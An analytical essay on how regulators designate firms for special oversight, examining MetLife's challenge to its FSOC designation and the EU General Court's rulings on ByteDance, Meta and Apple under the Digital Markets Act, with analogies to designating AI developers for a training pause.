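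An appeals court that agreed would still have had to address the promise in the guidance to assess vulnerability. Abramovsky and colleagues suggested reading "vulnerability" as exposure to a certain kind of failure. Every bank takes deposits that customers can withdraw at any time and makes loans that it can't quickly call in, so even a bank that is unlikely to fail is exposed to runs, which tend to spread. A regulator can identify that weakness without estimating how probable a run is. MetLife objected that FSOC had divided its six categories into two groups, and that this reading gave both groups the same purpose.

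### Cost as a risk

Collyer had treated the cost of designation as a "risk-related" factor because it might weaken MetLife. The government thought this reading was too broad, because all ten listed factors concern the danger that a company poses to others, and the eleventh, "other risk-related factors", should cover the same sort of thing. Even if cost did qualify, the government argued, Congress had let FSOC decide which such factors it "deems appropriate". In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court considered a law that let the CIA director dismiss staff whenever he "shall deem" it necessary or advisable, and said that such wording "fairly exudes deference".

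FSOC also doubted that designation would cost MetLife billions. Its only immediate effects were supervision and a few specific duties, such as preparing a wind-up plan and getting approval for certain acquisitions. MetLife could object to the cost of the other standards when the Federal Reserve consulted on them. Bernanke and Volcker thought experience had already shown that a financial crisis costs the economy far more than reasonable regulation does. That is a good argument for having a designation system, but it doesn't show that designating any particular company is worthwhile.

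MetLife based its broader argument about consequences on *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). Under that decision, an agency acts arbitrarily if it ignores an important aspect of the problem. Whether designation would make a company weaker is surely important. MetLife pointed to General Electric, which had sold most of its finance arm's assets after FSOC designated the arm. FSOC could have replied that the sales made the financial system safer, and it later lifted the arm's designation.

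### An appeal without a ruling

The appeals court scheduled oral argument for 24 October 2016, according to FSOC's *Reply Brief for Appellant* (2016). It heard the case but had still not ruled fifteen months later, by which time a new administration had taken office and the two sides had settled. In FSOC's *Joint Motion to Dismiss* (2018), filed on 18 January, they asked the court to dismiss the appeal with prejudice, so the government could not revive it. The D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2018), issued five days later, has one sentence dismissing the case and another saying that no mandate would issue, and does not mention likelihood or cost.

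Collyer's ruling therefore stood, and MetLife stayed free of its designation. The ruling has little formal weight as precedent. The Supreme Court noted in *Camreta v. Greene* (2011) that a district judge's decision does not bind other judges in the same district, or even the same judge in a later case, so a court hearing another company's challenge could disagree with Collyer.

The ruling has mattered more than this suggests, because it is the only detailed judicial opinion on an FSOC designation and lawyers plan around it. Barney Frank, one of the Dodd-Frank Act's two namesakes, took it seriously enough to say that supporters of regulation would want to amend the act if the Supreme Court eventually upheld the ruling, according to American Banker's *Frank, Dodd Mount FSOC Defense in MetLife Case*.

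### FSOC's guidance since 2016

FSOC has since changed its own answer twice and proposed to change it again.

| Guidance | Does FSOC assess the likelihood of distress? | Does it weigh costs against benefits? |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | FSOC said no, Collyer said yes | No |
| 2019 | Yes | Yes |
| 2023 | No | No |
| 2026 proposal | Yes | Yes |

In 2019 FSOC said it would assess the likelihood of a company's distress and carry out a cost-benefit analysis before designating it, roughly as MetLife had argued it should. It also said it would first try to deal with risky activities across the market. FSOC's *Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Determinations* (2023) replaced this policy in November 2023 and dropped both assessments. The March 2026 proposal would restore them, and Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) described it as consistent with Collyer's opinion. The US Treasury explained that, under the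 proposal, FSOC would designate a company only if the expected benefits justified the expected costs and regulating activities had not dealt with the risk.

Jonathan Gould, who has a vote on FSOC as Comptroller of the Currency, is one of the officials supporting the change. According to American Banker, he worked on MetLife's challenge as a private lawyer. He argued that a cost-benefit analysis would let FSOC check whether treating a company like a bank would reduce the danger.

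FSOC took comments on the proposal until 14 May and had not made it final by its meeting on 29 September. *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026), a Treasury account of that meeting, reports that FSOC approved a budget and the minutes of its last meeting, but mentions no vote on the guidance. The 2023 guidance therefore still applied, and FSOC's own policy did not require it to assess likelihood or cost. But its leadership wanted to do both, and FSOC had not used the 2023 guidance to designate anyone.

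Debevoise's *Back to the Future* (2026) calls the two assessments "interrelated", and a made-up example shows why. Suppose that a company's failure would cost the economy $500 billion, and that supervision would halve the chance of failure. If the company has a 1 in 100 chance of failing each year, supervision is worth $2.5 billion a year. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, supervision is worth only $25 million. With compliance costs of $100 million a year, FSOC should designate the company in the first case but not in the second. The result of a cost-benefit test therefore depends on a number that FSOC's supporters believe nobody can estimate, and a regulator could get either result by choosing a different guess.

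A company designated under the 2023 guidance could no longer argue that FSOC had broken a promise to assess likelihood. It could still argue that FSOC had ignored cost, because Collyer based that part of her ruling on the statute and *Michigan v. EPA*.

### How the Supreme Court has changed the test

Courts would also decide a new case under different rules. In 2016 the government relied on *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. It told the appeals court that even if "risk-related" could include cost, FSOC's narrower reading was at least reasonable. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide a statute's meaning for themselves, though they may learn from the agency's experience.

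FSOC would therefore have to persuade a court that its reading of section 113 was the best one, and it might well succeed, given the wording. The Court also said in *Loper Bright* that Congress may still give an agency discretion, for example by using a word such as "appropriate". A judge might decide independently what counts as a risk-related factor and then leave FSOC to choose which of those factors to use.

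The government had also asked for deference to FSOC's reading of its own guidance, under *Auer v. Robbins* (1997). The Supreme Court narrowed that doctrine in *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019). Courts now defer to an agency's reading only if the text is genuinely ambiguous and the reading reflects the agency's considered judgment, among other conditions. Considered judgment might not have been the hardest condition for FSOC to meet, because it had already set out its interpretation in the designation itself, although MetLife called that interpretation "made-for-litigation".

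Courts have, if anything, become more deferential to agencies on facts and predictions. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) concerned an 88-mile railway in Utah that would carry crude oil. A lower court had faulted the federal rail regulator for not studying more closely how the line would affect drilling and refining elsewhere. The Supreme Court reversed, and told judges to give agencies substantial deference on how far to trace such effects and in how much detail. The environmental law at issue requires only a study, so the ruling doesn't apply neatly to designation. Still, FSOC would probably cite it if a court wanted a fuller account of how losses would spread.

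Another 2025 decision, *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments*, is closer to Collyer's first finding. Makers of flavoured e-cigarette liquids claimed that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had rejected their products for lacking evidence that it had not asked for in its guidance. The Court applied the rule from *Fox* on changes of policy, but found that most of the guidance was too noncommittal for the FDA to have contradicted it. FSOC could argue that its 2012 guidance was also noncommittal, since FSOC warned in it that it would not apply the six categories as a formula. MetLife would answer that a stated aim of assessing vulnerability is fairly specific.

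The FDA had also told applicants that their marketing plans mattered, but then did not read them. The Court told the lower court to reconsider whether that mistake was harmless. A firm might therefore prove that a regulator ignored its own guidance and still lose, if the regulator would clearly have made the same decision anyway. In MetLife's case, FSOC had said that no single consideration was decisive, so MetLife argued that any one error was enough to undo the designation.

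### Harms with no track record

Much of the case for FSOC applies more strongly to AI. Regulators have records of insurer failures going back many decades and still could not agree on what they implied for MetLife. There is no such record for catastrophes caused by AI models. A regulator required to estimate a given developer's probability of causing one would have to invent most of the inputs, and the developer's experts could invent different ones. The worry about timing also applies, because a developer that expected the regulator to name it once it came close to a dangerous capability would have a reason to finish its training run first.

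Leaving out likelihood makes it hard to choose between AI developers. FSOC could leave it out and still tell companies apart, because the damage from a failure depends on the company. MetLife had many large counterparties and a big securities-lending programme, while a small insurer has neither. With AI, the damage may depend much more on the model than on who built it. A model that can help its users make a biological weapon is dangerous whether the largest or the fifth-largest developer trained it. Security and release plans make some difference, but developers differ mainly in how likely they are to reach that capability soon. A regulator that did not consider likelihood would therefore give up its best reason for naming one developer and not another.

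Under arbitrary-and-capricious review, a court would expect the regulator to explain why it named one developer and not another. "If this developer built a dangerous model, the results could be catastrophic" is true of anyone with enough chips, including some firms that the regulator would not want to pause. The regulator might point to a developer's computing power, staff and previous models, much as FSOC pointed to leverage and short-term funding. But these facts matter mostly because they make the developer more likely to succeed in building a dangerous model, so the regulator would still be judging likelihood. It could rank developers or sort them into broad groups without giving a probability for each.

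The argument for designating without estimating cost is weaker for a pause than it was for MetLife. In 2016 the government could argue that the main burdens of designation lay in the future and that MetLife could contest them then. A pause takes effect at once, and its purpose is to stop training runs. A legislature could still decide that the danger justifies the cost for every developer that meets the criteria. After *Loper Bright*, writing that decision into the law would be safer than hoping a court would read "risk-related" the way FSOC did.

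## The case for presuming from size: ByteDance's challenge in the EU

A legislature can also decide in advance which facts are enough to designate a firm, so that the regulator does not have to explain how the firm would cause harm, as FSOC had to with MetLife. EU legislators decided that a large enough firm whose service has enough users is probably a gatekeeper, so the DMA presumes that it is one unless the firm rebuts the presumption.

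The argument for presuming from size is largely about speed. The General Court explained in its ruling on ByteDance's designation that EU competition law applies only after a firm has acted, and that the Commission must then investigate complicated facts case by case. EU legislators thought this did not work well for digital markets, where users and businesses can lose their alternatives quickly. They also wanted to cover powerful firms that are not dominant under competition law.

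A presumption also leaves it to the firm, which has more of the relevant information, to argue for an exception. The Commission can count a platform's users fairly easily, but the firm knows much more about who they are, how long they stay and how its products fit together. If the firm has a good reason to be treated differently, it can probably explain that reason faster than the Commission could discover it.

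The financial thresholds are relevant because high EU turnover suggests that a firm already makes money from its users in the EU, and a high market value suggests that it could soon do so. But neither proves that businesses depend on the firm. Some firms will exceed every threshold without being gatekeepers, so the fairness of the system depends on how hard it is for them to rebut the presumption.

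### From notification to judgment

ByteDance launched the current version of TikTok in the EU in August 2018. When it notified the Commission on 3 July 2023, it argued that TikTok was a video-sharing platform, not a social network, and had not met the user thresholds in each of the last three years. It also argued that the presumptions did not hold even if TikTok had met the thresholds. The Commission sent its preliminary views on 26 July, and ByteDance replied a week later. The Commission decided that ByteDance's arguments were too weak to justify a market investigation and designated the company on 5 September. The process took nine weeks from notification, far less time than FSOC took with MetLife.

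ByteDance sued in November and, after failing to get interim relief, lost on 17 July 2024. By then it had dropped part of its original case, accepting that TikTok was a social network and that the company met the thresholds for all three presumptions. TikTok had 125 million monthly users in the EU in 2022, almost three times the threshold of 45 million. ByteDance's EU turnover was below the €7.5 billion threshold, but its global market value was above the alternative threshold of €75 billion.

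The court therefore did not ask whether the Commission had proved that TikTok was an important gateway. It asked whether the Commission was entitled to find ByteDance's counter-arguments too weak. (ByteDance also complained about its right to be heard and about unequal treatment, and lost on both.)

### How strong a rebuttal must be

The firm bears the burden of proof, meaning it must produce the evidence on a disputed point, as Recital 23 in the DMA's preamble explicitly states. The standard of proof, or how strong the evidence must be, caused more argument. Article 3(5) requires "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that "manifestly call into question" the presumptions.

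ByteDance argued that the Commission had asked for more than this by writing that the firm needed "convincing" evidence. The judges agreed that it would be wrong to require evidence that conclusively disproved a presumption. But the Commission had used the word "convincing" only once, and elsewhere it had followed the wording of Article 3(5). The judges also examined how the Commission had handled each of ByteDance's arguments about TikTok as a gateway, and found no sign that it had applied a stricter test in practice.

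ByteDance argued for a much lower standard, under which the Commission would have to open a market investigation if the firm raised doubts or offered prima facie evidence, meaning evidence that supports a claim until someone answers it. The court held that this was too little. It concluded from the words "exceptionally" and "manifestly" in Article 3(5) that the standard is high, and that a firm must show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumptions are in question. Wolters Kluwer's *The DMA's Little Piece of Heaven*, a commentary on the judgment, said the court had clarified the standard once and for all, though ByteDance soon appealed on this point.

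The formula is less demanding than it sounds, because a firm only has to show that the presumption is open to serious question. It does not have to make it highly plausible that it isn't a gatekeeper. A firm could meet that standard, get a market investigation, and still be designated. But according to Wolters Kluwer's *Take a Big Basket, Everyone Looks Small*, an account of the appeal hearing in May 2026, every service that had gone through such an investigation had escaped designation, including Microsoft's search engine Bing, its browser Edge, and Apple's iMessage. The Commission had accepted Samsung's arguments about its own browser without an investigation. So firms can rebut the presumption, and ByteDance had good reason to fight over the standard, because getting an investigation might have been the hardest part of avoiding designation.

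Opera, which makes a rival browser, sued the Commission for not designating Edge. InfoEUROPA's *Sentencia TGUE. Asunto T-357/24 (Opera Norway v Commission)* (2026) lists the issues in the General Court's judgment of 2 September 2026, including whether Opera had the right to sue and whether the Commission had given adequate reasons.

The judges in ByteDance's case were more generous about what kind of evidence a firm may use, allowing non-numerical evidence that relates directly to one of the presumptions. The recital mentions only one fact that bears on whether a firm's position is entrenched: the number of years it has met the user thresholds. The court reasoned that if firms could use only that fact, they could never rebut the presumption of an entrenched position, because meeting the thresholds for three years triggers it. The court also accepted that a firm need not take "excessive or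 unrealistic steps" to rebut a presumption.

### Why TikTok was not an exception

ByteDance argued that its market value came mostly from its business in China and revealed little about its impact in Europe. TikTok's EU revenue was at most 5 percent of ByteDance's worldwide revenue. The court replied that the threshold concerns global value because a firm can use money from China to strengthen its position in Europe. ByteDance said its Asian businesses faced cultural and regulatory barriers in the EU, but it had not shown that these kept it from using its wealth there, and TikTok's rapid growth suggested they did not.

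ByteDance's most substantial argument was that TikTok's users were not locked in. Most of them multi-home, meaning they also use rival services. In its data, about 82 percent of TikTok's users also used Instagram and 77 percent used Facebook, while only 48 percent of Instagram's users and 38 percent of Facebook's used TikTok. Businesses could therefore reach most of the same people without TikTok.

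The judges thought multi-homing was normal among social network users. On every network in ByteDance's data, more than 65 percent of users also used two others. If multi-homing were enough to rebut the presumption, hardly any social network could be a gatekeeper, even though the DMA expressly covers them. ByteDance's figures also didn't show how much people used each service. The Commission had found that users, particularly young people, spent more time on TikTok than on other networks, so a business that sells to young people might need TikTok even if its customers all have Instagram accounts.

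ByteDance also argued that the imbalance in its figures showed that TikTok, unlike its rivals, did not retain its users. The court attributed the imbalance to Facebook and Instagram having been well established in the EU before TikTok arrived. A difference in size would also explain much of it. Suppose Instagram had 250 million users, twice as many as TikTok. Then 82 percent of TikTok's users would be about 103 million people, or 41 percent of Instagram's users, which is not far from the 48 percent that ByteDance reported.

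The court was less persuasive on whether businesses depend on TikTok. It held that TikTok only has to be an important channel that businesses need a TikTok account to use. Nearly every social network, including tiny ones, requires an account, so that part of the test can't help identify the gateways. The court's finding rested mostly on the number of users.

ByteDance also argued that it had no ecosystem, a set of connected services like those of Meta or Google's parent company, Alphabet, that makes it harder for users to leave. The Commission thought it had one that included the video-editing app CapCut. The court did not need to decide who was right. ByteDance had not described how its services in the EU related to one another, although it was in the best position to do so. TikTok had also reached about half the size of Facebook and Instagram by 2022, so any lack of an ecosystem had evidently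 not held it back.

Finally, ByteDance argued that it was a challenger to the real gatekeepers. It said that Meta and Alphabet had copied TikTok's short videos with Reels and Shorts, which were growing quickly, and that many users and advertisers had left TikTok. The court accepted that TikTok had been a challenger in 2018, but thought it had since become a gatekeeper. New users had at least made up for those who left. Competition from Meta and Alphabet didn't help ByteDance's case much either, because the DMA is mainly meant to let firms that are not gatekeepers compete. Even if three very large firms take users from one another, smaller ones may still find it hard to enter the market.

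### Errors that made no difference

The General Court did find mistakes in the Commission's reasoning. The Commission had dismissed ByteDance's low EU turnover as irrelevant because ByteDance had passed the alternative test of market value. The court held that this was a legal error. Low turnover cannot rebut the presumption by itself, because a firm would then in effect have to pass both tests before the Commission could designate it. But it could help rebut the presumption if combined with other evidence that the firm has only a limited presence in the EU.

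The Commission had also refused to consider advertising figures, since the DMA treats online advertising as a separate core platform service. The court disagreed, because both services run on TikTok and some businesses use both. Advertising revenue could be one sign of how much TikTok matters to businesses that want to reach its users.

An error leads to annulment only if it could have had a decisive effect on the outcome, and the court found that neither the error on turnover nor the one on advertising could have. Low turnover could have mattered only in combination with ByteDance's other arguments about its impact on the EU market, and those had all failed. On advertising, the Commission had also rejected ByteDance's argument because the evidence was too weak. ByteDance's figures on how actively businesses used TikTok covered only those that had formally registered with it, an option that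 had existed only since 2022 and only in some EU countries. The figures also left out ways that businesses reach people without buying advertisements, such as posting their own videos. The court likewise excused the Commission's failure to tell ByteDance, before designating it, that it thought ByteDance had an ecosystem.

The burden of proof explains much of the difference from MetLife's case. FSOC had to show, step by step, how distress at MetLife could cause damage across the economy, and a gap in that reasoning could undo the designation. The Commission started with a presumption that ByteDance did not contest, and had to explain only why ByteDance's arguments were too weak to call it into question. An error in one of the Commission's replies would not by itself have removed the presumption.

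*Take a Big Basket, Everyone Looks Small* criticises this way of reviewing a designation. Its author suspects that ByteDance would have lost even if it had proved every point about whether TikTok was an important gateway, and that designation will always follow once the Commission has made up its mind. ByteDance complained that the Commission had looked at its arguments one by one and never as a whole, but the court noted that ByteDance gave no specific reason why considering them together would have changed the result. The criticism may still be partly right. Microsoft, Apple and Samsung have rebutted the presumption, but they did so by persuading the Commission, not a court.

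### Cost, policy and late evidence

ByteDance had ended its notification with separate arguments about the DMA's purpose. It argued that the law was supposed to help challengers compete with established platforms, and that designation would burden a challenger with heavy compliance costs and make it harder to expand into new markets. It also accused the Commission of reading Article 3(5) so narrowly that firms could no longer use it to correct "false positives", cases in which a firm meets the thresholds but is not really a gatekeeper. Finally, it argued that the principle of proportionality required a market investigation.

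The Commission disregarded all of this, and the court agreed that it could. A firm rebuts the presumptions by showing that it has no significant impact, does not provide an important gateway, or does not hold an entrenched position. ByteDance's policy arguments addressed none of these, since TikTok could be an important gateway even if its compliance costs were enormous.

Collyer had reached the opposite result on cost, but under a law that lets FSOC consider other risk-related factors. EU legislators had left the Commission much less discretion. The General Court's ruling means only that a firm cannot use the cost of being a gatekeeper as evidence that it is not a gatekeeper. The court did not decide whether the DMA's duties are worth their cost, and ByteDance had not asked it to strike down the law.

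The court also refused to consider evidence that ByteDance had not given to the Commission. ByteDance calculated in court that TikTok had only 5 to 10 percent of the combined users of nine platforms, including YouTube, LinkedIn and Reddit. It compared this with Microsoft's case, but Microsoft had given the Commission its figures in time. They showed that Bing accounted for 3.6 percent of search-engine activity and was 25 times smaller than Google Search, and that Edge accounted for 5.8 percent of browser activity and was ten times smaller than Chrome. ByteDance had given the Commission nothing comparable about TikTok's scale.

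The judges based the refusal on the need for speed under the DMA. A firm must present its arguments with its notification and say which of the three requirements each one concerns. The court then reviews how the Commission assessed the material it had. A firm may raise something new in court only if it is contesting a point in the decision that it had no chance to comment on earlier.

The judges applied this rule strictly. At the hearing, ByteDance used a chart to argue that smaller firms had also contested its position. Some of the data had been in the notification, but ByteDance had used them there to argue that TikTok was not an important gateway, so it could not now use them to argue that its position was not entrenched. The court added that the chart contained too little evidence to prove much anyway. ByteDance did have to guess which evidence would matter before it had seen the Commission's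 preliminary views. But the nine-platform figure would probably not have changed the outcome. The court thought the comparison was wrong because several of the platforms were not social networks, and almost any service looks small when compared with enough others.

### The appeal

ByteDance appealed on 26 September 2024, according to Agence Europe's *TikTok goes to Court of Justice of EU*. The Grand Chamber, the Court of Justice's panel of 15 judges for important cases, heard the case (C-627/24 P) on 12 May 2026, according to The Next Web's *TikTok asks Europe’s top court to scrap its gatekeeper status* (2026).

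ByteDance mainly argued that it only had to call its gatekeeper status into question, not prove it wrong, as Crofts (2026) reported in *ByteDance argues EU court wrongly assessed its rebuttal of tech gatekeeper status*. It said Article 3(5) contains two tests. To escape designation, a firm must show that it is an exception. To get a market investigation, it should need only arguments that are supported by evidence and bear on the presumption. ByteDance said the General Court had made rebuttal far too difficult by applying one high standard to both. The Commission replied that there is only one standard. The judges asked whether the two tests would not lead to the same result.

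ByteDance's reading makes some sense. A firm has one chance to submit its arguments and can't know in advance how much evidence the Commission will want, so it seems reasonable to require less evidence at the first stage and more during the investigation. But the word "manifestly" applies to the first stage too, and it is hard to see how a firm could manifestly call something into question by raising a few doubts.

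The two sides also returned to multi-homing. Foo (2026) reported in *TikTok challenges EU 'gatekeeper' status at Europe's top court* that ByteDance's lawyer said 70 to 80 percent of TikTok users also use other platforms. The Commission's lawyer answered that particular groups of users might still depend on TikTok.

In an opinion on 15 October, Advocate General Andrea Biondi advised the court to dismiss the appeal. According to Schrepel, Biondi kept the standard of "a high degree of plausibility" but called the General Court's use of the word "exceptionally" unfortunate. He wrote that a firm's arguments must be "genuinely compelling, with no easily identifiable weaknesses". This wording is still demanding, but it focuses on the quality of the arguments rather than on how unusual the firm is. If several platforms had compelling arguments, none should fail because the others had succeeded.

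Biondi also agreed with ByteDance about what happens once a firm meets the standard. Article 3(5) says that the Commission "may" then open a market investigation, and at the hearing the Commission had claimed some discretion over whether to do so. Biondi thought the Commission could not reject the firm's arguments without an investigation. The Commission could presumably still accept them at once, as it did with Samsung. Biondi's reading would not help ByteDance if its arguments fell short, but it would require the Commission to investigate before designating a firm that had made a strong case.

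The opinion covers only part of the appeal. The Court of Justice had asked Biondi to consider two parts of ByteDance's first ground and the Commission's request to replace some of the General Court's reasoning. Schrepel counts three parts of ByteDance's case that the opinion does not address. The Court of Justice had not given judgment by early December 2026, so the General Court's ruling still stood.

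### False positives and ordinary competition law

At the hearing, ByteDance's lawyers again complained of false positives, telling the judges that a law meant for entrenched technology giants was also catching fast-growing challengers, Courthouse News reported. The Commission replied that TikTok's rapid growth was the reason to apply the law, which was supposed to restrain platforms before they became too powerful to challenge.

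TikTok is a weak example of a false positive, because it had nearly three times as many users as the threshold required and was still growing. The complaint would be stronger from a firm that only just met the thresholds and left out an important piece of evidence. Such a firm might lose even though it was not a gatekeeper, because the General Court would not consider the missing evidence.

Schrepel criticizes the method. He compares designation with the ordinary EU law on abuse of a dominant position, Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, and finds that the DMA reverses it on four points.

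| | Abuse of dominance | Designation under the DMA, on Biondi's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the burden of proof? | The Commission | The firm, once it meets the thresholds |
| How strong must the firm's evidence be? | The ordinary rules of evidence apply, even if a very large market share suggests dominance | It must make it highly plausible that a presumption is in question |
| When can the firm produce it? | During the investigation, or for the first time in the General Court | With its notification |
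| What must the Commission do with it? | Analyse evidence that the firm's conduct could not shut out rivals | Investigate further only if the evidence meets the standard |

Schrepel searched 1,061 judgments for the phrase "high degree of plausibility" and found it only in the ByteDance ruling. Biondi cited twelve judgments in his opinion, none for a rule of competition law. Schrepel does not call this a legal mistake, because EU legislators designed the DMA to work this way. But he and Godefroy de Boiscuillé have argued that the DMA regulates much the same conduct as Article 102 and achieves the same results with less evidence.

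The usual defence is that the two laws do different things. When the Commission finds that a firm has abused a dominant position, it is accusing the firm of breaking the law and can fine it. A designated gatekeeper is not accused of anything and only has to follow certain rules from then on. This seems a good reason to require less evidence for a designation than for a fine as long as the rules are fairly mild, but it becomes less convincing the more a designation burdens the firm.

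### A presumption about AI developers

A legislature could use the same method for a pause. It might presume, for example, that any developer with more than a certain amount of computing power could cross the capability threshold within a year, and let developers show that they are exceptions. The EU's AI Act already has a similarly worded procedure for large AI models. FSOC's approach leaves open how to choose between AI developers without estimating how likely each one is to cross the threshold. A presumption would address this because the legislature would make one rough estimate for all developers when it set the computing cutoff. The regulator could then name several rivals within weeks.

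How well this presumption works depends on how closely the number behind it tracks what the law is concerned with. User counts track the DMA's concern closely, because a service becomes an important gateway mainly by having many users. Computing power is less closely related to danger. If developers learn to train an equally capable model with a quarter of the computing power, some could cross the capability threshold without triggering the presumption. The regulator would then need something like the DMA's separate route for firms below the thresholds, and would have to make the case for designation itself.

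Firms would also argue about what to count. ByteDance first claimed that TikTok was a different kind of service. Apple claimed that its App Store was several services rather than one. The General Court rejected Apple's argument on 8 July 2026 and upheld the company's designation, according to Xinhua's *EU court upholds decision designating Apple as gatekeeper under Digital Markets Act* (2026). A developer might similarly argue that two training runs are separate, or that the chips it rents to customers do not count as its own computing power.

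The ByteDance ruling suggests which rebuttals might succeed. A developer whose best model was far behind the one that triggered the pause would have a case somewhat like Bing's, provided it supplied the comparison at the start. But if it also had plenty of money and was catching up quickly, the regulator could give the court's answer to ByteDance, that present weakness is a poor guide to what a rich and fast-growing firm will do next. Pointing to its careful testing would not help much if every other large developer tested carefully too, just as multi-homing did not set TikTok apart from other social networks.

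Unlike ByteDance, which could have described its services and counted their users, a developer would have to show that a model it has not yet trained will lack a dangerous ability. Nobody can prove that conclusively, and even good tests of earlier models leave room for surprises. A law that demanded conclusive proof would leave developers no way to rebut the presumption. A developer might be able to meet a standard of "a high degree of plausibility", for instance by showing that it had too few chips available for training.

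If a court followed Biondi's reading, a developer that met this standard would be entitled to an investigation before the regulator could name it. Under the DMA, such a delay gives a platform some months without new duties. A developer could use those months to finish the training run that the pause was supposed to prevent. The legislature would have to decide whether to pause developers during the investigation, which would stop some that had already given good reasons to think they were exceptions.

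## How current and how specific the evidence on each firm must be

The Commission looks at a platform's last three financial years to decide whether it meets the DMA's user thresholds. The platform may have changed since then, and a firm that wants to avoid designation has a reason to change it. Past figures should be enough if speed matters most, because the firm can no longer alter them. But if a designation has to fit the firm, the regulator should examine the firm as it stands on the day of the decision. The General Court had to choose between these positions in June 2026, when it ruled on Meta's challenge to its designation.

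### A change five weeks before the decision

Meta notified the Commission on 3 July 2023, the same day as ByteDance, and the Commission designated Meta on 5 September. It contested the designation for Marketplace, where Facebook users advertise things for sale, and Messenger, a chat service.

The DMA covers Marketplace only if it is an "online intermediation service", one that businesses can use to offer goods or services to consumers. Meta said Marketplace was for private sellers. The Commission replied that many businesses were selling through personal profiles, and it estimated their number with a measure similar to one Meta had used internally. It counted "power sellers", people who had posted at least 28 listings in some month of the year, with at least 80 percent of their listings in one category. It found more than 100,000 in each year from 2020 to 2022, above the DMA's threshold of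 10,000 business users.

On 31 July 2023 Meta limited everyone to 20 listings per category per month, or 5 for vehicles, car parts and property. A power seller needed at least 23 listings in one category (80 percent of 28), so nobody could qualify any more. Meta had told the Commission in its notification that the limits were coming, and confirmed on 3 August that they were in force.

In its decision on Meta, the Commission said it had to consider information from 2020 to 2022, so changes made in 2023 were irrelevant. The EU's General Court held that this was a legal error (*Judgment of the General Court*, 2026). Under the DMA, the Commission looks back three years when it counts users, but the law sets no such period for deciding what kind of service a platform is. The ordinary rule of EU law therefore applies, and judges assess a decision on the facts and the law at the time the institution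 adopted it. The judges also pointed out that a firm must report any material change while the Commission is reviewing its notification. That duty would make little sense if the Commission could ignore what the firm reported. By the hearing, the Commission had given up its original position.

The Commission argued instead that it had considered the new limits anyway, so the error made no difference. The judges found very little of this analysis in the decision. The Commission had written that people posting 20 furniture listings or 5 property listings a month "could still be considered business users depending on the factual circumstances". It had not said which circumstances mattered, and it had described the limits as future ones when they were already five weeks old. In court it made better arguments, for example that a seller could still post 240 listings a year in one category and that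 a single listing might cover many items. But none of these arguments were in the decision, and the judges annulled the designation for Marketplace.

The court did not find that businesses had left Marketplace. A trader who used to advertise 30 sofas a month is still a trader when Meta allows only 20, so the Commission may well have been right that Marketplace still had business users. It could perhaps have checked how many former power sellers were still posting as much as the limits allowed. Wolters Kluwer's *The Chicken or Egg Dilemma*, a commentary on the judgment, concludes that the Commission should not have designated Marketplace in any case, which goes further than the court did. The Commission had chosen a measure that Meta could reduce to zero, and it did not explain why Marketplace still had business users once Meta had done so.

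The ruling had little practical effect. Meta had tightened its controls on business sellers again in December 2023 and January 2024, and in April 2025 the Commission removed Marketplace from the list because it no longer had 10,000 business users. The Commission therefore called the impact "limited" (Agence Europe, *European Commission expects “limited” impact following cancellation of Meta’s designation as gatekeeper*, 2026). *EU court partially sides with Meta* (Desmarais and Hajdari, 2026) described the ruling as largely procedural.

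Meta could still pursue the case because removal from the list applies only from the day it happens, while annulment undoes the designation from the start. Meta had been bound by the DMA's rules for Marketplace since March 2024, more than a year before the removal. By then it had redesigned parts of the service, for instance letting people use it outside Facebook, and Wolters Kluwer suggested that Meta might now sue for damages. A developer that won its case after a pause had ended would be in a similar position, since no court could restore the lost months of training.

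### Why Messenger stayed on the list

Meta argued that Messenger was just the chat function of Facebook. The judges disagreed, because Messenger has its own mobile app, people can use it after deactivating their Facebook accounts, and Meta offers businesses special tools for it. Meta's annual report had listed Messenger separately from Facebook. At least 80 percent of Messenger's daily users also used Facebook the same day, but the judges attributed this to Meta's decision to require a Facebook login.

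Meta also wanted the Commission to leave out people who used Messenger only as part of Facebook. The court held that anyone who sends or receives a message during the month is a user, and that the same person can count towards both services.

Some of the evidence on Messenger was older than the evidence on Marketplace. The figure for business users came from a single week in 2020, extrapolated to cover the years up to 2022. The judges accepted it because a firm has to count its own users, and Meta had supplied the data and offered no better estimate. The result was also so far above the threshold of 10,000 that even a large error would probably not have mattered. The Marketplace designation failed because Meta had pointed to a specific recent change that might have altered the answer and the Commission had not dealt with it, not because the evidence was old.

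The rule about dates can also work against the firm. Meta gave the court a survey in which users described chat as a fundamental part of social networks. The judges said the Commission could hardly be blamed for ignoring the survey, because Meta had carried it out after the designation.

Meta's attempt to rebut the presumption failed because its evidence was not specific enough. It claimed that Messenger carried at most 5 percent of communications between businesses and consumers, but it had used a method from competition law without explaining why that method was relevant. It also said that 73 percent of people used more than one messaging service, but that figure covered only Germany in 2021, and Meta had no data on how much time people spent on each service. The judges applied the same high standard of proof as in ByteDance's case. They wanted specific evidence from the Commission on what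 Meta had changed at Marketplace, and from Meta on why Messenger was an exception.

### Deciding what counts as one service

Meta wanted the Commission to treat two services as one. Apple, by contrast, wanted its separate app stores for the iPhone, the iPad, its watches, its computers and its television devices to count as five services. Only the iPhone store met the thresholds by itself, but the Commission designated Apple for all five together.

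On 8 July, the General Court of the European Union upheld the Commission's treatment of Apple's five app stores as a single service (*Judgment of the General Court*, 2026). The court based the number of services on the wording of the DMA's definitions. The DMA defines an app store as a service through which developers offer software to users, without mentioning the device. Apple had shown that people visit the stores at different rates and download different kinds of apps, but they use all five to get apps. Apple objected that the Commission had treated its operating systems as separate services. The judges replied that the device matters there because the DMA defines an operating system by the hardware or software it controls.

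Apple had also told the Commission that it would soon launch a headset, the Vision Pro, with its own app store, and it argued that the Commission's approach would automatically cover every store Apple ever opened. The judges answered that the designation covered only the stores Apple had notified, and that the Commission can revise a designation if the facts change substantially. News of a planned product was therefore not enough to change the decision. Unlike Meta's limits on listings, the headset made no difference to the legal question, because the definition of an app store doesn't depend on the device.

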